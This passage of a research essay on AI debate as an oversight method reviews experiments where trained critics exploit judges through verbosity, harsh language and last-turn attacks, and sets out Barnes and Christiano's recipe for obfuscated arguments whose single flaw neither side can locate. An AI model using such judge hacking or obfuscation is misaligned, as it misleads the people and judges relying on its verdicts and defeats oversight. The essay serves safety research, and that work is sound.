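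In one comparison planned in advance, however, the judge with the larger lead was exploited sooner. A 3-billion-parameter judge was further ahead of the smaller model than a 7-billion-parameter judge was of the larger one. The 3-billion judge started accepting half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected after about 26 training steps, and the 7-billion judge after about 90. Wang had only twelve pairings, too few to separate the judge's skill from the gap statistically, and the judge was smaller than the model in only one of them. The result is still some evidence that the gap alone doesn't determine how quickly a judge is exploited.

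### What the word limit did

The most important result for extrapolation comes from the preliminary runs without a word limit, where the critic won almost every debate with long replies. Kenton and colleagues add in a blog post on the work that accuracy collapsed during that training. Training was stable with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words.

If 70% of the solutions are right, a judge that always sides with the critic has an error rate of 70%, well above what guessing would give. The change in error came from one line in the rules. The models and problems are the same as in the stable runs, so a curve plotting error against question difficulty or the capability gap would show no movement along its horizontal axis.

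The team hasn't reported at what length, between 150 words and no limit, the trouble starts. At 150 words the critic already used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated, but accuracy held. A stronger critic might do in 100 words what took this one several hundred. But as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, a tighter limit leaves less room to explain a subtle error. Someone moving to both harder questions and stronger debaters might need a looser limit for the questions but a tighter one for the debaters.

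The critic also has the advantage of seeing the solution before replying. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), prompted models took turns debating moral dilemmas and other subjective questions, and the judge favoured whichever spoke second. The questions had no answer key, so the experiment gives no error rate, but it suggests that judging is biased towards the critic even before any training.

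Adding judges might help if their biases differ. In the later experiments by Carro and colleagues, which used prompted debaters, going from three AI judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. If most judges were copies of one model with the same mistaken belief, a majority vote preserved the mistake.

### Critics that objected to everything

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the problems came from the MATH dataset. Solutions became more accurate during training, but the judge increasingly rejected correct ones, because critics had learned to use harsh language to call them incomplete or inadequate. In a four-turn version, the critic learned to agree with the solution first and attack it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

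The main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. When the judge was instead a copy of the debaters' own model, with no initial gap in general capability, judge error on correct solutions still rose with training, but more slowly. These plots come from a single random seed, so the speeds are uncertain.

Solutions improved even though the judge got worse. This can happen when the judge still accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. For example, if the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, and 70% of solutions are right, its error rate is 57.5%, which is worse than guessing. But a right solution earns four times the reward of a wrong one on average, so training still favours right solutions.

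For this reason, the DeepMind team is not very worried about dishonest critics. They plan to keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, and they compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. This is reasonable if the aim is a better proposer, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to rely on the judge's verdicts. It also means that the judge's error rate may have risen even when a paper reports better answers.

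### A cheaper stand-in for training

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-N sampling to imitate training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one. A weaker open model then estimated the probability that each solution was right after reading each critique. With these scores, the team could calculate what a more strongly optimised proposer or critic would have chosen. If N solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (N) by score, the chance that best-of-n picks the one with rank r is

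(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance when n = 1, 18% when n = 10 and 33% when n = 20.

On programming problems, choosing the solution the judge liked best raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary prompted critic countered this, but optimising the critic as well made no measurable difference on programming, visual puzzles or formal proofs. A rebuttal round helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on proofs. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, and the team says sampling noise could hide a small benefit from a better critic.

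In preliminary runs, by contrast, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic must train alongside the proposer. The most likely explanation for the difference is that a best-of-N proposer choosing among 20 solutions has little chance to learn a fixed critic's weaknesses, whereas one that trains for many steps can.

Best-of-N also handles each question separately, so it can't carry a trick from one question to the next, which may be a serious limitation. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their data, gains in reward transferred better to new problems when the reward came from the judge than from the true answers. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors are similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each question. If so, a trick learned on easy questions could keep working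 on hard ones.

### Why the results differ

Kenton and colleagues think Wells's problems were too easy for the models. The starting model could already solve most of them and judge most of the solutions, so it had little left to learn. This could easily lead a critic to make spurious objections. A critic that concedes correct solutions can win at most 5% of its debates if 95% of solutions are right, but up to 30% if 70% are right. It therefore gains more from learning to find real errors when the problems are harder.

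The debaters also differed in how much they could reason. Wells's group limited each response to 768 tokens, including the reasoning, which Kenton and colleagues believe artificially weakened the model. Kenton's debaters were more capable models and could reason privately at any length before writing. Gould's debaters had no private reasoning, so a critic would often announce several flaws and withdraw them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had stopped trusting it. Harsh language takes no reasoning, so a critic that can reason only briefly has more to gain from it.

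No experiment has changed these factors one at a time. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because when DeepMind's critics had no word limit, they failed in much the same way as Wells's.

### Judge hacking is not obfuscation

In one of Wang's examples, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The trained model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. An opponent could have found the error and refuted the answer in one line by pointing out that the sum is 41. This makes it a case of judge hacking rather than an obfuscated argument, which an opponent cannot refute so briefly.

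The nearest thing to obfuscation in these experiments is one of the programming problems at Arcadia Alignment. The solution used a search that could skip the cheapest option. Even the strongest critic, which suspected this flaw, couldn't find an input that made the program fail, and every example it worked through came out right. Optimising the critic made the results on this problem worse. A critic that could run code might well have found a failing input, so the flaw was probably out of reach only for that critic under those rules.

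It can be hard to tell which failure has occurred. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on the true answers and found that it learned to label solutions right or wrong reasonably well, but was slow to learn to convince the judge. They suspect the judge was noisy or hard to persuade. But a critic can also detect that an answer is wrong, perhaps because it got a different one, without being able to identify the faulty step. Telling these explanations apart would require locating the flaw and checking whether the critic could have found it.

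The rates of hacking and obfuscation don't predict each other. A judge that recomputes every sum is safe from Wang's example, but it can still accept a long argument whose bad step the critic can't find. If critics can find every error in a task, obfuscation is impossible, but a judge biased toward long replies could still get most debates wrong. A word limit or a better-trained judge might bring hacking close to zero without changing the rate of obfuscation.

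## Why might obfuscation become possible only past a threshold?

An opponent has to find a hidden flaw to refute it. Hiding a flaw is therefore pointless while arguments are short enough to check completely, but past some length the opponent can no longer check everything and may miss the flaw.

### Flaws that neither side could find

Barnes and Christiano ran into this in 2020, while improving the rules of their human debates. To stop dishonest debaters from dodging, they made each side break its answer into explicit claims. The next round was about one disputed claim, and whoever won the last round won the debate. They also let debaters cross-examine a copy of their opponent, saved when it made a statement, so that it couldn't change the meaning later. (With people, a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate stood in for the copy.)

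These rules help an honest debater who knows which claim is wrong. But dishonest debaters could often make arguments in which neither side knew.

The recipe for obfuscation is fairly simple. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It asserts the sub-claim and asserts that the sub-claim implies its answer. It then defends each assertion in the same way.

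Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic. Suppose F is false, and nobody in the debate can tell whether A is true. The dishonest debater claims

A

A ⇒ F (if A is true, so is F)

If A is false, the upper claim is wrong, and if A is true, the lower one is. Exactly one of them is wrong, but an opponent who can't settle A can't say which. To defend A, the debater picks another undecided statement, B, and claims

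B ⇒ A

(B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

If A is true, both of these are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. The debater can split A ⇒ F in the same way, giving four claims, of which one is false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

If the debate follows one claim per round, the dishonest debater has to split only ten claims and doesn't have to write out all 1,024, while its opponent has 1,024 claims to search.

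### Why "you can't show me the flaw" doesn't settle it

The judge could adopt a rule that an argument stands unless the opponent shows what is wrong with it. Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with this rule using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has found. Suppose the debate is about whether the number is prime. The honest debater can quickly run a test that proves it isn't, without finding its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither range contains one. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if it could reliably tell which, it could keep halving the range until it had factored the number.

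Under that rule, the dishonest debater wins. If the judge instead believes a debater who says there must be a flaw somewhere, the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof that the test works. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one side vouches for and the other calls flawed without saying where.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would defeat debate. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof about the test would be easy to find, whereas a factor of RSA-2048 would not. They saw no such difference with the physics questions. The honest arguments were also long, and one mistake could ruin them. In the examples they published, less than half of an honest argument took around 30 claims. At the bottom of an argument, the two sides sometimes disagreed only about whether a claim was nearly certain or 96% likely. The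 judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable.

Honest arguments get this long because experts often can't give a layperson their real reasons. A physicist may know how to approach a problem because she has solved hundreds like it. To convince a lay judge, she has to justify that instinct or construct an argument that doesn't rely on it. An expert can therefore be justifiably 90% sure of many answers but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would make a layperson equally sure.

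This also undermined the theoretical hope. The 2018 theorem about PSPACE assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters' computing power is limited, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions the debaters have the resources to verify. In complexity theory, this corresponds to a much smaller class called MA, which covers problems whose solutions have short proofs that a fast randomised procedure can check.

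### Three conditions

Obfuscation leads to a wrong verdict only if the dishonest side can build an obfuscated argument, the honest side can't find the flaw with the time and computing power it has, and the judge can't use the argument's form as grounds to dismiss it. All three conditions can fail on easy questions and hold on hard ones.

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a five-item receipt adds up. The dishonest debater has little material for an obfuscated argument, because both debaters can settle every relevant claim. The honest debater can check all five prices, and a 200-step argument would give the judge good reason to be suspicious, because adding five prices takes far fewer steps. Now suppose they disagree about whether a multinational company's accounts are sound. Many relevant claims can't be settled by either debater, the honest debater can't check every transaction,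 and even an honest argument would be very long.

Whether a debater can obfuscate also depends on its capability. A weak debater might contradict itself after twenty steps, while a stronger one could keep thousands of steps consistent. Greater capability could also help the opponent search for flaws, so it isn't obvious which side gains more.

Because the errors require all three conditions, they can stay rare at first and then increase quickly. If each condition holds independently on 10% of questions, all three hold on 0.1%. At 50% each, all three hold on 12.5%, and at 90% each, on 73%. But the conditions are probably not independent, because longer arguments make all of them more likely. If they always held on the same questions, this delay would disappear.

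### A toy case

Suppose a dishonest debater's argument has exactly one flaw, and each added step doubles the number of places where it may lie. The opponent can check 2^40 places, or about 1.1 trillion. The judge accepts the argument if the opponent doesn't show a flaw. With n steps there are 2^n places, so beyond 40 steps

error rate = 1 − 2^40 / 2^n

| Steps | Chance that the opponent finds the flaw | Judge error rate |
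|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 0% |
| 40 | 100% | 0% |
| 41 | 50% | 50% |
| 42 | 25% | 75% |
| 45 | 3% | 97% |

The error rate covers only debates in which the dishonest debater uses such an argument, so guessing does not set a lower limit on it. Someone who measured it at 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps would get zero each time.

The zero error rates come from assuming that the opponent finds every flaw in the places it checks and that the judge always understands the correction. Errors then rise steeply because the number of places doubles with each step. If each step instead added a fixed number of places, equal to a fortieth of the number the opponent can check, errors would still start after 40 steps, but they would reach only 2% at 41 steps, 11% at 45 and 50% at 80.

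The number of flaws matters just as much. If 1% of the places contained a flaw, an opponent that checked 500 at random would have a more than 99% chance of finding one, however long the argument was. The jump also occurs only if the opponent has to search blindly. If it could tell at each split which half contained the flaw, it would need only 45 choices to find the flaw in a 45-step argument.

The judge's rule also matters. A judge who rejected every argument longer than 40 steps would never fall for this trick, but would also reject every honest argument that long.

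Giving the opponent more computing power only raises the threshold. An opponent that could check a thousand times as many places could handle about ten more splits, but the dishonest debater could then add ten more.

### Making the prover find the mistake

The honest debater in these examples knows that something is wrong but not where. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) introduced a protocol in which the honest debater can win with only that knowledge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version, which corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

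One debater, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The next round is about that subclaim, and this repeats until they reach a claim a human can judge directly. The prover earns points for correctly identifying the direction of the estimator's errors, with more points for bigger errors.

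Suppose the prover defends a false answer with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which one. In an ordinary debate, the opponent would have to attack one, and would pick a true one nine times out of ten. Here, the estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still indicate that they aren't all true, because it also gives probabilities for combinations of subclaims.

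If the prover picks a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. If a human judges the subclaim straight away, the prover's expected gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

To do better, the prover would have to know something about where its own flaw is.

But a dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against an honest prover. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the answer depends on every one. The estimator says exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. It is completely wrong about the answer but only ten percentage points off on each subclaim, so the prover has no large error to point to.

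For this reason, the protocol needs honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the chance of getting the wrong conclusion is at most ρ × ε. The argument with ten essential subclaims has ρ = 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. If there are 90 studies, 60 are favourable, and at least 15 of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. A dishonest estimator would therefore have to be off by an average of 25 percentage points on the favourable studies to cast doubt on the conclusion, which gives ρ = 4.

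An honest prover is guaranteed to beat any estimator if its argument is stable and it can answer all the subclaims correctly. For any dishonest prover, whether or not its argument is stable, there is an estimator that uses somewhat more computing power than the prover and keeps the prover's average reward low over many questions. In theory, developers could tell from the prover's average reward whether training had worked, because it would fall below a known level if the prover couldn't make honest, stable arguments.

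These guarantees are hard to turn into a training method. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers. The bound on the estimator's work also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model as prover and estimator on reading comprehension questions. They report that the models fell into degenerate strategies, such as exploiting the estimator's weaknesses, and attribute this to a mismatch between the theory and the way models learn. Their explanation may be right, but results from models this small are weak evidence for it. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator on labels from a stronger model, instead of having it compete for the reward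 as the theory assumes.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) use a simpler protocol without the probability estimates. Alice breaks her answer into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to mistakes in individual subclaims, and if he is right, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using weights calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that one. A human judges the final claim.

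If Alice says that two thirds of the papers on a topic support her when most don't, at least a quarter of the papers she cites must be wrong, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of finding a bad one by checking a paper at random. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single bad one could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can still object to that argument if he knows how its conclusion depends on the subclaims, even if he doesn't know which subclaim is false.

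With sensitivity at most ρ (the same number as in prover-estimator debate) and d rounds, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and there are five rounds, the probability is at least 1 in 1,024. By comparison, with 99 subclaims per round, there would be about 9.5 billion claims to check at the bottom. An honest Alice who can make a sufficiently insensitive argument never loses, so the debate can be repeated. About 4,700 repetitions would catch a lie 99% of the time.

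Li and colleagues' guarantee is stronger because it holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But it assumes the human always judges correctly. Suppose the human wrongly rejects 1% of true claims and makes no other mistakes. In the five-round example, an honest Alice would then lose 1% of debates and a dishonest Alice could lose as few as 1.1%, so a single loss would be very weak evidence of dishonesty.

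### The threshold is still there

Neither protocol makes it possible to verify every long argument. Li and colleagues prove a limit on what any protocol can do if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for it. If every split in an argument has sensitivity at least ρ and the claims at the bottom are all different, then for any way of making m checks there is a false case that is hard to distinguish from the true one. The probabilities of accepting the two differ by at most

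m / ρ^d

The toy case follows this formula. A split into two claims that must both be true has a sensitivity of 2, so with 2^40 checks and 45 splits the limit is 2^40 / 2^45, or about 3%, which equals the opponent's chance of finding the flaw. Each split has a sensitivity of only 2, so limiting the sensitivity of individual splits isn't enough, and the number of rounds has to be limited too.

Past the threshold, a judge who accepts arguments unless someone finds a flaw will start accepting false ones. Under the new protocols, true answers instead start losing when the only available arguments for them are too fragile.

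Wrongly rejecting an argument that a new AI system is safe usually just causes a delay, while wrongly accepting one could be disastrous. But the problem described in 2020 was how to tell honest fragile arguments from dishonest ones, and a rule that rejects both doesn't solve it. Many mathematical proofs are fragile in this sense because they depend on every lemma. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use the protocol for messier, more empirical ones. This would help with mathematics, but not with a long chain of informal reasoning in which every step matters.

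### Reasons to doubt that it matters in practice

Everyday arguments differ a lot from cryptographic puzzles. People choose the primes behind a number like RSA-2048 so that nobody can find them, and a failed search reveals almost nothing about where they are. A false claim about history or engineering usually conflicts with many other things people know. If someone says a bridge can carry twice its real load, an opponent could check the steel, the design or the records of similar bridges, and any of these might expose the error. Real evidence also tends to come from several independent sources, which makes honest arguments more stable than the toy case suggests.

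The physics debates are the main counterevidence, since nobody designed those questions to hide anything. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaws except by looking at every claim. However, when a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts, the reply was "not systematically". An honest argument with a hundred or so claims also has far fewer than a trillion places to look. A person may not be able to check them all in a short debate, but an AI debater could check them one by one. So the experiment shows that people can hide flaws from each other, but not that a current model couldn't find them.

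Another objection is that a stronger dishonest debater would face an equally strong opponent. In the toy case this doesn't help, because adding steps takes so much less computation than searching them. But a stronger opponent may also understand the subject better, and that could help far more than a faster search. A good mathematician can often tell which lemma in a suspicious proof is too good to be true, so she doesn't need to check every line with equal care. Better understanding also makes obfuscated arguments harder to build, because it leaves fewer relevant claims that neither debater can decide. Li and colleagues' limit doesn't rule this out, because it counts only checks against human judgement, not the opponent's own ability to recognise false claims.

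Even an opponent that can point to the flawed lemma needs an argument against it that the judge can follow. If its reason for doubting the lemma is that it has seen thousands of proofs and this one looks wrong, the judge cannot verify that, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound proof. Better understanding therefore removes the threshold only where debaters can turn it into short or stable arguments, and nobody has measured how often they can do that on hard questions.

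## Would a smooth trend warn of a threshold?

A smooth trend in judge error would warn of an obfuscation threshold only if some questions crossed it well before the rest and researchers tested enough questions to notice. Otherwise, the error rate could stay flat until shortly before most verdicts go wrong.

### A bend beyond the last data point

Suppose judge error is flat up to some point and climbs steeply after it, and every measurement comes from before that point. A straight line would fit the measurements well, but so would any line that matches it over the measured range and bends later. The fit therefore can't show whether there is a bend, or how far past the strongest measured model it lies.

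The straight line then scores better on the Akaike information criterion, because the bend adds a parameter without improving the fit. This makes the line a sensible description of the data, but it isn't evidence that the trend won't bend beyond the observed range.

Even a bend inside the data could go unnoticed. Suppose only the strongest model is past the bend, its rating is 20 points above the level line, and each rating has a standard error of 20 points. Bending the line to fit that model's rating raises ln L by at most about 0.5, but an extra parameter meets the criterion only if it raises ln L by more than 1.

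Engels and colleagues found a flat line for debaters. In their double-ReLU model, this could mean either that general ability makes no difference to debaters or that no tested debater has reached the point where the line starts to climb. The strongest model they list has an Arena rating of 1,377, so their data can't show whether the line bends above that rating.

Extending the earlier example shows how much this matters. In that example, the judge is rated 100, the debaters are rated 0, and the judge is right 64% of the time. Suppose these debaters have an Arena rating of 1,377, and we replace them with debaters who have an Arena rating of 1,777. The table assumes that after a bend, each Arena point adds one point to the debaters' rating.

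| Where the debaters' line bends | New debater rating | Predicted judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 64% |
| At 1,700 | 77 | 53% |
| At 1,400 | 377 | 17% |

All three lines fit the existing models equally well.

Engels and colleagues called the flat line an expected result of debate's adversarial nature, presumably because a better model argues better on both sides and the gains cancel. That mechanism is a stronger reason than the fit to expect the line to stay flat. But the gains would stop cancelling once obfuscated arguments became possible.

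### When thresholds differ between questions

In the toy case with 2^40 places to check, every question had its threshold at 40 steps. Real questions would have different thresholds. Suppose the thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 40 steps, and the judge gets a question wrong whenever the dishonest argument is longer than that question's threshold. The share of questions that fail then depends on how spread out the thresholds are:

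| Steps in the argument | Standard deviation of 5 steps | Standard deviation of 1 step |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1% | practically 0% |
| 30 | 2.3% | practically 0% |
| 35 | 16% | practically 0% |
| 38 | 34% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 50% | 50% |
| 42 | 66% | 98% |

With the wide spread, errors increase gradually, so someone who had measured up to 35 steps would know that something was wrong. The same measurements would show no sign of a problem with the narrow spread, even though nearly every question fails at 42 steps.

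The wide spread seems more realistic for a varied set of questions. In the toy case each step doubles the search, so if two thresholds are five steps apart, one question takes 32 times as much search as the other, and if they are one step apart, it takes twice as much. Questions about history, chemistry and accounting could easily differ by more than a factor of two, though logic problems generated from one template might not.

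Even the gradual rise is hard to see at first, because judges also make ordinary mistakes. Suppose a judge gets 10% of verdicts wrong for reasons unrelated to obfuscation, and researchers run 500 debates. The standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 500) ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3 percentage points. At 30 steps, obfuscation adds at most 2.3 points, or about 12 wrong verdicts on top of the usual 50. Researchers who compared 500 debates with short arguments and 500 with 30-step arguments would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. To find it four times in five, they would need about 2,900 debates at each length. They would also have to rule out a duller explanation, such as judges getting tired of long transcripts.

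The questions researchers can measure may also have higher thresholds than the ones they care about, because questions with trusted answers tend to have short, decisive arguments. If the measured questions had a mean threshold of 50 steps and the same spread of 5, only 0.1% of them would fail at 35 steps, compared with 16% of the questions researchers care about.

The capability gap between successive models also matters. If one generation of debaters can keep an argument consistent for 25 steps and the next can do so for 40, the error rate from obfuscation rises from 0.1% to 50% in a single release, even with the wide spread. The underlying curve is smooth, but there are no measurements between those two points.

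### Sudden abilities in language models

Researchers have argued since 2022 about a similar question, whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones wouldn't predict it, and collects dozens of examples. On arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped well above chance at 13 billion parameters.

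A flat trend can mislead because performance may improve at a larger scale, as it did on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. But PaLM, which had the same general type of architecture and about five times as much training compute as the largest of those models, scored above chance.

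Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to write a five-digit sum and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole sum right with probability p^5:

| Accuracy per digit | Whole sum correct | Average number of wrong digits |
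|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

The same arithmetic outputs show little progress and then a surge if only perfect sums get credit, but steady progress if wrong digits are counted. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic in roughly the second way, the surge disappeared. Using more test problems, they also found that even the smallest models beat chance on whole sums, which smaller tests had been too coarse to show. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

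This doesn't account for every jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already pointed out that some jumps occur on classification tasks, where answers can't be partly correct. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted performance against a model's loss (its error at predicting text) instead of its size. On the exam-style benchmarks MMLU and C-Eval, performance started to improve only once loss fell below a certain level, even when the score was the probability the model gave to the right answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks in several continuous measures at the same point in training.

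*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes that the jumps "evaporate" and criticises a formula that the sceptics used to detect them. The formula divides the full range of scores by the typical difference between neighbouring models. For four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, it gives 85/10 = 8.5, far below the cutoff of 100, although most people would call the last step a jump. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

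*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that partly reconciles the two sides. Most scaling plots show one model of each size. Zhao's team trained hundreds of small models at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that hadn't, and the groups remained distinct under a continuous score. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but the most common result jumped suddenly at the size where the successful group became the larger one.

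This matters for debate because experimenters usually test one version of each model. Suppose 10% of training runs at some size would produce a debater that can make obfuscated arguments. A single run would fail to produce one 90% of the time, while 20 runs would produce at least one 88% of the time. In the addition experiments, the first successful models appeared abruptly, but at sizes well below the one where most runs succeeded. Repeated training could therefore give an early warning that a plot of single runs would not. Repeating the training of large models would be very expensive, so Zhao and colleagues used small ones and, for a language model experiment, retrained partly reset models.

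A smooth continuous measure doesn't by itself make a jump predictable. Wei and colleagues found that loss on six emergent tasks improved while accuracy stayed near chance, but this didn't let them predict when accuracy would rise. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes testing whether a fit to the model's confidence before the jump can predict the jump's position, but this has not yet been shown.

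Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted the timing in small models. Across 30 training runs, the formation of a known internal component predicted when the model would learn to continue repeated patterns, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a median lead of about 15% of training. But in a language built to mislead this method, the component also formed in all ten runs where the ability could not develop. Howe avoided these false alarms by adding a condition based on how the ability works. Doing the same for obfuscation would require knowing which internal changes precede it.

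### What carries over to a verdict

A judge's verdict is scored as either right or wrong. If the sceptics are correct about such all-or-nothing scores, judge error is more likely to change suddenly, because a smooth change in the judge's beliefs can suddenly change its verdicts.

Suppose a judge's confidence in the right answer is 85% on one set of similar questions, then 75%, 65%, 55% and 45% on successively harder sets. The judge always picks the answer it finds more likely, so its error rate is 0% on the first four sets and 100% on the fifth. Schaeffer and colleagues could fairly say that the metric created this jump. But a developer acts on the judge's verdicts, and the verdicts on the fifth set are wrong either way. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute over emergent abilities also depends on what a score means for actually mastering a task.

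The sceptics' reasoning is still useful for prediction. In this example, anyone who recorded the judge's confidence would foresee the problem. The sceptics' formula for whole sums also applies to long honest arguments. If a judge correctly accepts each true claim 99% of the time and must accept every claim, an honest debater loses 10% of debates with 10 claims, 26% with 30 and 63% with 100. Researchers could estimate the acceptance rate from short arguments and use it to forecast losses in longer ones, provided that the rate stays the same and the judge's mistakes are independent.

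Obfuscation doesn't have to follow this pattern. In the toy case, the opponent finds every flaw up to 40 steps and shows it to the judge, so the judge has no reason to become less confident as the arguments get longer. Its confidence could stay near 100% and then change as suddenly as its verdicts. More test questions also help less than they did with arithmetic. A model that can't add almost never writes a correct five-digit sum by luck, so a few correct ones stand out, whereas a few obfuscated arguments are easy to miss among 50 ordinary mistakes. (Schaeffer's team noted that they knew of no studies measuring whether human judgement itself has thresholds of this kind.)

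### When a better optimiser changes its strategy

Debate training rewards a model for persuading the judge, so it may resemble reward hacking more than learning arithmetic. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained systems of different sizes on nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings (traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose control and an Atari game), then scored them on the true goal, meaning what the designers wanted. More capable systems did worse on the true goal in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five the decline came suddenly at some model size.

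One of the four involved a car merging onto a motorway. The true goal was to keep average journey times short, but the reward was the average speed of all cars. Smaller models learned to merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway wouldn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never arrived. There is little room for a gradual change between merging carefully and not merging.

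Pan and colleagues concluded that such shifts come with little warning and that extrapolating visible trends won't catch every case. In debate training, the judge's approval corresponds roughly to average speed, and judge hacking to stopping on the slip road. Having a judge who is usually right may not prevent judge hacking, since the flawed reward and the true goal were also strongly correlated in most of Pan's cases.

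The flawed reward also rose quickly at the sudden shifts, which might at least look suspicious. This sign might not appear in debate, because a debater that argues against its own copy wins half the time whatever strategy it discovers. Pan's team also proposed training detectors to spot when a system's behaviour departs from that of a trusted system, but such a detector would catch a shift only after it had happened.

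The systems were small and specialised, and model sizes varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, so some shifts might have looked more gradual with more sizes in between. Four of the nine flawed rewards did no harm, and one caused harm without a sudden shift. The experiment shows that sudden failures can happen under a flawed reward, but not how likely they are in debate.

### The case for trusting trends

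Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), depends on general AI capabilities growing fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps. Shah, Irpan and colleagues call this the approximate continuity assumption. It doesn't cover how fast capabilities grow over time, since automated research could make all these inputs grow much faster. If the assumption is right, developers can test safety methods on each new generation of AI and find their flaws before the stakes get much higher.

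They argue first from history that large jumps are rare in technologies many people are trying to improve, because overall progress combines many smaller advances. They also cite a study that predicted an AI model's average error across 17 tasks to within a percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power. On individual tasks, most reported jumps were no larger than 50 percentage points. A literature search found only a few cases where a model went from chance to above 90%, and the two they describe each involved at least about ten times more training compute.

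This is good evidence about broad capabilities, and it makes some surprises less likely, because developers have more chances to notice a rising error rate if each new debater is only somewhat better than the last. But the forecasts aren't always precise enough for debate. Another study that Shah and colleagues cite predicted broad benchmark scores after a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. That is larger than many of the judge error rates measured so far.

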